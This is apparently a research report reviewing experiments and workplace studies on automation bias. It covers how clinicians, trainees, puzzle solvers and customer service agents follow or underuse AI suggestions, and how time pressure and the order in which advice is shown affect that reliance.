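A high error rate increases the total damage from wrong suggestions, but not necessarily the share of them that people follow. It might even reduce that share by making people suspicious. The AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, compared with 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%) in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Based on the accuracy figures in the table, inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 78% of the time if 2.3% were, assuming they were no worse at noticing wrong suggestions when these were rare.

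The radiologists also spent less time on each image as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They may have been checking less, or just getting used to the display.

Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes a smaller experiment on omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and more briefly when the AI had flagged nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, these researchers also tested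 readers without AI, but both studies used sets of cases with an unusually high number of AI errors.

### Doctors using language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with training in AI could resist such answers. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

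Other physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

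The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the help that correct advice gave, rather than from harm caused by the errors. Another limitation, which Sánchez points out, is that every participant had taken the training course. The trial shows that training did not prevent automation bias, but it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

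*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used AI diagnoses hidden from the doctors to estimate how many wrong answers the AI had caused. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate diagnostic assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them. The cases were difficult, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of them.

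Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. Most of the matches would therefore probably have happened even if the suggestion had been hidden, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, seeing a wrong suggestion made doctors about 40% more likely to make the same mistake, which is closer to the pooled 26% than to the mammography result.

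The assistant also raised the adjusted chance that doctors included the right diagnosis among up to three answers, from 62% to 75%, while the average consultation lengthened from 329 to 364 seconds. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 percentage points worse with the assistant, although this was an exploratory analysis. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

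*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment that recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, doctors corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Those 23 are about 3% of all decisions, compared with about 7% for the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues.

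Doctors were initially right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. Citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported the AI, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The doctors had good reason to trust answers with supportive sources, though those answers were sometimes wrong. On questions that three doctors had rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. The sample was also small, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the citations themselves.

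### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reached an apparently opposite result. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays using the image alone or the image with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Because most of these diseases have no definitive test, the researchers used the combined judgements of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answers.

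The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but access to the AI did not improve their average accuracy. Access to the clinical history did. High-confidence predictions from the AI made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The AI's predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident.

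Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy deserved, which the researchers call automation neglect. In their model, this mistake alone would only reduce the benefit of AI. Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, then notices a faint shadow and puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. The AI also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the AI's prediction were based on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 9 to 1. If it is based on the same shadow, the odds should stay near 3 to 1, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too confident.

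The researchers calculated that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. This holds only if radiologists keep combining the evidence badly. If they learned to do it well, many more cases would be worth giving to both together.

Doctors may also fail to use good advice from language models. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median reasoning score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the researchers did not measure which.

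People can give AI too little weight overall and still follow some of its wrong answers. Suppose a radiologist's own reading favours "no disease" by 3 to 2, and the AI wrongly favours disease by 9 to 1. The radiologist treats the two as independent but halves the AI's influence by taking the square root of its odds, so 9 to 1 counts as 3 to 1. The combined odds still favour disease by 2 to 1, and the radiologist replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This would count as automation bias in an experiment that examines only wrong suggestions, like the mammography experiment. But an experiment that averages over all predictions could show that the same person relies on AI too little.

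### Evidence from working clinics

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of copying in real care. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with each patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not.

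Tao and colleagues examined whether specialists were copying the AI's assessments, which might have made their notes differ from notes about patients who had not used the chatbot. A classification model could tell the two sets of notes apart only a little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content.

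The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it gives little indication of how often specialists accepted a wrong suggestion. The researchers did not plant errors. The reports clearly contradicted the specialists' notes in only about 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the topic, and most of the other cases not counted as agreement had no specialist note to compare. If the AI usually wrote what the specialist would have written anyway, copying it would barely change the notes. Many specialists also seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

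Clinicians do follow wrong automated advice outside simulations. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The readings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate is well below the figures for mammograms.

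### Why the results differ

How often professionals follow wrong advice depends partly on their expertise. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, some trainees saw a reasonable estimate and others saw a misleading one. Junior trainees recommended the right next step 77% of the time with reasonable estimates and 45% with misleading ones. For senior trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%.

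The senior trainees resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the advice they received was easier to check. The trainees read written descriptions of what the scans showed, and the misleading estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. Someone who knows the field can quickly see that a description of a typical cancer does not fit a low risk estimate. The radiologists had to find and interpret the signs in the image themselves, so they had less information to check a wrong category against.

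Sánchez makes a similar suggestion about language models. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to make one. The suggestion is untested, though it fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about advice that is hard to verify. In customer service, an agent can compare a return period with the order record in seconds, but may need much longer to check a draft that explains why a device keeps losing its connection. People can still follow wrong advice when it is easy to check. The students in the flight simulator had the correct readings on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

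Some of the gap between the two experiments may also reflect when people saw the advice. Chanda's doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the AI's suggestion with the image. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

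Wrong advice also does less damage when people would often have been wrong without it. In the Madrid simulation, doctors without the assistant put the right diagnosis first about half the time. Wrong advice therefore had fewer correct diagnoses to change, which helps explain how an assistant that was wrong in more than a third of cases could still improve their results. By contrast, the flight students without an aid responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid failed, so students who made an error because of the aid would almost always have been right without it.

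These problems may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. If that result holds generally, a customer service agent might be just as likely to send a wrong draft written by a senior colleague. AI could still cause more errors in total, because it can supply a draft for every message.

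The error rate could be higher or lower in real work than in simulations. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, because skipping a check in a simulation harms nobody, but they may also have less time. The doctors in Qazi's study had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each written case, while the specialists in the Chinese hospitals saw each patient for three to four minutes, with others waiting outside.

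## What time pressure does to the use of AI advice

Haste makes people's decisions worse, with or without AI advice, but its effect on how often they follow the advice is less clear. In some experiments, people under time pressure followed it more often, while in others they followed it about as often or less often. The effect seems to depend largely on whether following the advice is the quickest way to finish.

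### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. Suppose an agent must either give or refuse a refund. The agent's leaning can be pictured as a marker on a line with "refund" at one end and "refuse" at the other. Each thing the agent notices moves the marker a little. A misread date can push it the wrong way, but on average it drifts towards the right answer, and the agent decides when it reaches either end.

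In evidence accumulation models, time pressure brings the two decision thresholds closer together, so the person decides sooner and on less evidence. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that this reduces accuracy because random errors in perception and memory tend to cancel out over time, and a quick decision leaves less time for that to happen.

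In the simplest version of the model, a suggestion moves the starting point towards the suggested answer, so the agent needs less evidence to accept that answer than to reject it.

Let v be the average speed at which the marker drifts towards the right answer, a the distance between the two ends, and z the distance from the wrong end to the starting point. If the random movement has a standard size of 1, the chance of reaching the wrong answer is

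error = (exp(−2vz) − exp(−2va)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

Suppose v is 1 and the ends are 2 units apart for an unhurried agent and 1 unit apart for a hurried one. Without advice, the marker starts halfway. Wrong advice moves the start to 30% of the way from the wrong end (z = 0.3a), and right advice moves it to 70% (z = 0.7a). An unhurried agent given wrong advice starts at z = 0.6 and has an error rate of (0.301 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018), or 29%.

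| Chance of error | No advice | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (a = 2) | 12% | 29% | 4% |
| Hurried (a = 1) | 27% | 48% | 13% |

These percentages illustrate how the model behaves and are not fitted to data, but the general pattern is realistic. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people using an aid in a simulated air traffic control task were more accurate than unaided workers when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

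In the example, haste raises the error rate after wrong advice by 19 percentage points, but it also raises the error rate without advice by 15. Most of the extra mistakes would therefore have happened without the advice. Wrong advice adds 17 points to the error rate when people have time and 21 when they are rushed. An experimenter who measured only how often people agreed with wrong advice would see agreement rise from 29% to 48%, and could easily conclude that haste had made people much more deferential.

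Correct advice also helps more under time pressure, preventing 14 errors in every 100 decisions instead of 8. In this example, advice has to be right at least 69% of the time to help an unhurried agent, but only 60% of the time to help a hurried one.

These results depend on how I modeled the advice. I set the head start as a share of the distance between the ends, so wrong advice moves the marker by 0.4 units when the agent has time and by 0.2 units when the agent is hurried. If it moved the marker by 0.4 units in both cases, a hurried agent with wrong advice would make a mistake 79% of the time.

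Advice might instead change the drift, which is how quickly people build up evidence for each answer. Strickland and colleagues describe earlier work with simulated air traffic control in which this happened. When the aid was no more reliable than they were, people mostly became slower to build up evidence against its recommendation. When it was more reliable, they also counted the recommendation itself as evidence for that answer.

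Suppose wrong advice slows the agent's drift towards the right answer, by enough to produce the same 29% error rate without haste. A hurried agent would then make a mistake 39% of the time, and the advice would add 12 percentage points to the error rate instead of 17. The model can therefore explain why hurried people make more mistakes, but experiments are needed to find out whether haste makes wrong advice more harmful.

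People may also be more cautious with advice from AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people looked at X-rays and accepted or rejected advice about whether a bone was broken. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice supposedly came from an AI rather than from other participants, although they accepted both equally often. In the best-fitting model, people needed more evidence before deciding on AI advice, but their starting preference for accepting or rejecting advice was the same for both sources. The extra caution persisted in another experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists. The effect is small, and pressure to answer quickly could easily outweigh it.

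### Logic puzzles with a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for one that worked but treated fewer symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules.

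In the main experiment, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned orange and then red, but participants could take longer. Participants worked without AI, with AI-before, with AI-after, or with a random mixture of the three. The table leaves out the mixture and counts a recommendation as flawed if it was wrong or second-best.

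| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Flawed advice followed, no timer | Flawed advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With AI-before, the timers nearly halved the time people took and raised the share of flawed recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. Some of that rise probably came from hurried people making the same mistakes without the AI's influence. But people with AI-after were also hurried, and their agreement with flawed advice rose by only 8 points. Seeing the recommendation first seems to have made time pressure more harmful, although the AI-after group also spent 14 seconds longer on each puzzle.

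Half of the flawed recommendations were medicines that worked, so the 59% is less alarming than it looks. Timers lowered the average score by 0.03 with either form of AI, compared with 0.15 without AI. People with AI and a timer scored higher than people with neither. Relying more on the AI was a fairly good response to having less time, at least with an AI that was usually right.

At the speeds in the table, someone using AI-before would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. With timers, their total score would rise from about 12 to 22, but they would also accept about 7 flawed recommendations instead of fewer than 3. This is a good trade if mistakes have minor consequences, as they do in puzzles about imaginary aliens. It could be a bad one if each mistake leads to a complaint or harms a patient.

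### Habits that outlast the timer

Swaroop and colleagues had first tried a different design, in which 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. With AI-before, participants followed flawed advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The difference seems to have been small because people kept working quickly after the time pressure was gone. Those who began without timers behaved differently in their first untimed shift than in their second, which followed a timed one.

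Practice could also have made people faster, and nobody did all four shifts without a timer for comparison. Comparing the two experiments gives a rough test, because participants in both spent 20 minutes on the puzzles and so had similar amounts of practice. With AI-before, people who never saw a timer averaged 76 seconds per puzzle, while people who had timers in alternate shifts averaged 48 seconds even in their untimed shifts. Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although the short shifts may also have created some pressure.

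If the same thing happens at work, people may not immediately go back to checking AI advice when they have more time. A support agent who gets used to checking AI drafts less during a busy holiday season could keep doing so in a quiet month. The experiment followed people for only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long such a habit lasts.

Participants who often followed flawed advice in the first half of the main experiment tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. Swaroop and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between this tendency and questionnaire measures of personality or enjoyment of thinking, but the questionnaires were short and may have missed a real one.

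Swaroop and colleagues found that, without time pressure, people who got AI-before on only some puzzles followed the AI's flawed recommendations more often than people who got it on every puzzle. They found no such difference among people under time pressure. They suggest that time pressure had already increased reliance and that making the advice scarcer did not increase it further.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

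The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure, with experts doing a familiar task. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, both with and without AI, and had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. AI may therefore have reduced the effect of time pressure on the experts, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

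The countdown didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. These negative consultations made up 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. Their average error rose from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the individual errors varied so much that an 8-point gap between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. The equal counts are not strong evidence of no effect on frequency either. The researchers acknowledge that 19 cases are too few to reveal a moderate change.

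The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI overall with the countdown was stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In the statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Part of this shift may have occurred because the experts' earlier estimates were worse. They had also made half of those under a countdown, and a rushed estimate predicts less reliably what the same expert will think two weeks later. A rushed estimate also deserves less weight, so a pathologist who knows they have only ten seconds to look at an image may be right to rely more on a program that has analysed every cell.

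A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the time pressure of a busy laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because many cases are waiting, not because each case has a time limit. A pathologist with a long queue can still spend five minutes on a difficult image and make up the time on easy ones, but a ten-second limit on each image prevents this.

### Cognitive surrender

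Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with handing over a limited task while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator. They also consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors. As this report defines automation bias, the two are hard to tell apart, because both involve letting a machine's answer replace one's own thinking.

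Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help with each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

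The first experiment had no time limit. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and the AI's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 80% of the time. Access to AI raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

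The 80% includes people who would have chosen the tempting answer without help, so the fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles. If having the chat available made no difference on the other puzzles, the fall was about 27 percentage points on the ones where they consulted it.

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly chosen puzzle.

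| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Opened the chat when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate without AI, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. If anything, it made them follow right advice less often, although Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit's effect differed between right and wrong advice (p = 0.10).

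Participants had to type a question and read the reply within the 30 seconds, and Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. If timed-out puzzles also counted as not following the advice, they would lower both timed figures in the last two rows. People who did answer in time might then have followed wrong advice more than 72.3% of the time.

Shaw and Nave argue that accurate AI protected people from the effects of time pressure. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the timed puzzles when its answer was right, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time and no AI. However, these chatbot users had chosen to use it, and they still did worse than similar users without a time limit, who solved 80%. Accurate AI made hurried people more accurate, but when Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, the time limit reduced accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both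 with accurate AI and without AI.

When the AI was wrong, its regular users solved 20% of the puzzles without a time limit and 12% with one. This 8-point drop was smaller than the 14-point drop on the puzzle without AI. But these users were already getting four out of five puzzles wrong, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and the smaller drop doesn't mean that rushing was safer when the AI was wrong.

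The third experiment replaced the time limit with rewards and feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. The combination therefore helped people catch more of the chatbot's errors, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, participants solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64% of the puzzles they did without AI.

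These results show that people often adopt a wrong answer, but are less informative about whether they stopped thinking. Someone might reason their way to ten cents on the bat-and-ball puzzle, then ask the chatbot and feel reassured when it agrees. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the studies were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use. Unlike a worker's usual questions, the puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer.

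### When haste makes people ignore advice

Other experiments suggest that hurried people can also use advice too little. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, asked people to inspect luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some had no help, while others had an automated aid with high or low reliability.

When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, less time worsened performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, less time worsened performance only for people without the aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rieger and Manzey found no benefit from time pressure in either experiment, although performance should have risen towards the aid's if haste had made people defer to a highly reliable aid.

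Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance, and a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues as evidence that it can increase reliance. They also mention a study of consumers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. The results probably differ at least partly because the experiments put people in a hurry at different points in the decision.

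In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to form a first answer without AI and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in different tasks, which involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. But when people had less time to reconsider, they were less likely to follow the AI and more likely to keep their own answers.

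The drift-diffusion model may explain this. Suppose an agent wrongly decides to refuse a refund before the AI correctly suggests giving one. The agent's own answer has the head start, so the marker begins 30% of the way from "refuse" to "refund". If the evidence favours a refund as strongly as before, the calculation is the same as for wrong advice in the earlier table. The agent keeps the wrong answer 29% of the time when not rushed and 48% of the time when rushed. In the model, haste makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or from them.

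This explanation fits the results of Cao and colleagues, and the large increase in reliance that Swaroop and colleagues found with AI-before. It fits Swaroop and colleagues' AI-after results less well, because agreement with flawed advice rose slightly under time pressure instead of falling. But in that study, people had limited time both to give their first answer and to reconsider it. Rushing the first answer may leave people less confident in it, which would make them more likely to switch, while having little time to reconsider would make them less likely to. The two effects could largely cancel out.

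Advice also takes time to use. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment had to open a chat and type a question, and those with 30 seconds did so slightly less often. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on emergency care and notes that clinicians often disregard tools they consider cumbersome or slow. If hurried people don't read the advice, it can neither help nor harm them. In the drift-diffusion example, they would make a mistake 27% of the time whatever the advice was, which is slightly less often than an unhurried person who reads wrong advice but much more often than one who reads right advice.

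People may need time to reject advice as well as to use it. In *Under Pressure*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, participants with enough time tended to disagree with poor AI advice. Time pressure weakened this tendency but did not make them rely more on good AI advice. It increased agreement with human experts only when their advice was highly accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time limits and financial incentives improved people's use of AI advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others.

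In most of these experiments, accepting the advice and rejecting it took about the same effort, often one click or key press. With suggested replies, sending the draft takes a second, while writing another answer may take a minute. An agent in a hurry may therefore accept the draft because rejecting it means more work, and also because they saw it before forming their own opinion. Haste probably increases reliance more here than it did in the laboratory, though none of these experiments tested this.

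The opposite can happen when the draft is long and the question is easy. An agent who remembers the 30-day promotion might type "Yes, you can still return it" without reading the four-paragraph draft. The customer gets the right answer, but if the draft also mentioned that she had been charged twice, the agent would miss it.

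## Suggested replies in customer service: speed, ratings and solved problems

Two large workplace studies found that suggested replies make customer service chats faster, but neither found a clear change in the average share of problems agents solve. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed agents at an American software company as they gradually got access to a suggestion tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

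### What the agent sees

The software company's tool was built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. During a chat, the tool processed both sides of the conversation and showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Brynjolfsson called the suggestions "strategically-timed hints" in CBS News' *Can AI help customer service reps help customers better?*. The developer had trained the tool on past chats, labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to the best agents' chats. The tool made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and 30% to 40% of chats normally had none.

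On Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, customers first deal with a chatbot that looks up the order and offers a standard solution. If that doesn't help, they can ask for a human agent, who sees their order history and a searchable library of standard replies. Agents with Alibaba's assistant also saw a box with two lines of text. The first identified the issue, such as a delayed exchange, and the second proposed a next step, such as offering to speed it up. The assistant covered only the start of a chat.

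The agent could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the message box and edit it, or ignore it and write something else. Customers saw only what the agent sent.

### More chats per hour

The software company's customers were small American businesses with questions about topics such as payroll, taxes and account access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. Of these, 1,636 used the tool, and most of those users got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. There were only two trainers and a limited budget, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's results after getting the tool with the change in other agents' results over the same months.

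Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to 2.27. Average handle time, here the length of a chat, fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change that chance could explain. Customer satisfaction stayed the same.

Nearly all of the gain came from handling more chats. Agents had been finishing 2.4 chats an hour and solving 82% of them, or 1.97 problems an hour. With the tool they finished about 2.77 chats an hour, which would give 2.27 solved problems at the same 82% rate. Shorter chats account for only part of the increase. Agents also had slightly more chats open at once: about 1.8 on average with the tool, up from about 1.7 before (2.4 chats an hour at 43 minutes each).

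Managers chose who got the tool first, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To reduce this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when the first member of each agent's team got the tool. The effects on handle time and chats per hour were almost identical, but the gain in solved problems was larger, at 0.55 per hour, because in this analysis the share of problems solved also rose significantly. The evidence that the tool made agents faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left the share of solved problems unchanged.

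The newest and least skilled agents gained most from the tool. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The least skilled fifth of agents, judged by their earlier speed, solution rate and customer satisfaction, solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth solved about as many as before, with small declines in their solution rate and customer satisfaction.

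Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the methods of good agents. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones after they got the tool, although changes in what customers asked about could also have affected the wording. Chats also became shorter, by about 10% for the most common problems and 14% for moderately rare ones. The tool had enough examples of the moderately rare problems to learn from, but an individual agent might not have.

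### Following suggestions and learning from them

Agents at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions they received, counting both copied text and typed messages that closely matched a suggestion. The 20% of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month with the tool became about 10% more productive, and the 20% who followed the most became nearly 25% more productive. This doesn't prove that following more suggestions would help everyone, since some agents may have followed more because the suggestions suited the problems they dealt with.

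Agents relied on the tool more over time. The third of agents who initially followed the fewest suggestions accepted less than 20% of them at the start, but that rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some top agents may have relied on the tool too much, accepting an adequate suggestion rather than taking the time to write a better reply.

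The tool occasionally stopped working for minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. During these outages, chats took 15% to 25% less time than before agents first got the tool, which suggests that they had not become dependent on it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the tool for longer, and it appeared in those who had followed many suggestions at the start but not in those who had followed few.

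These results suggest that agents learned something from the suggestions they sent. However, outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. The researchers also had no record of which individual chats ended in a solution, so they could not distinguish agents who had learned to diagnose problems faster from those who had learned to give quick but wrong answers.

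### Access and use at Alibaba

Alibaba's four-week experiment began on 23 January 2024. The company randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year's experience. Ni and colleagues compared both groups' results with those from the previous four weeks. Over the eight weeks, the agents handled 2.56 million chats, and customers rated about 15% of them.

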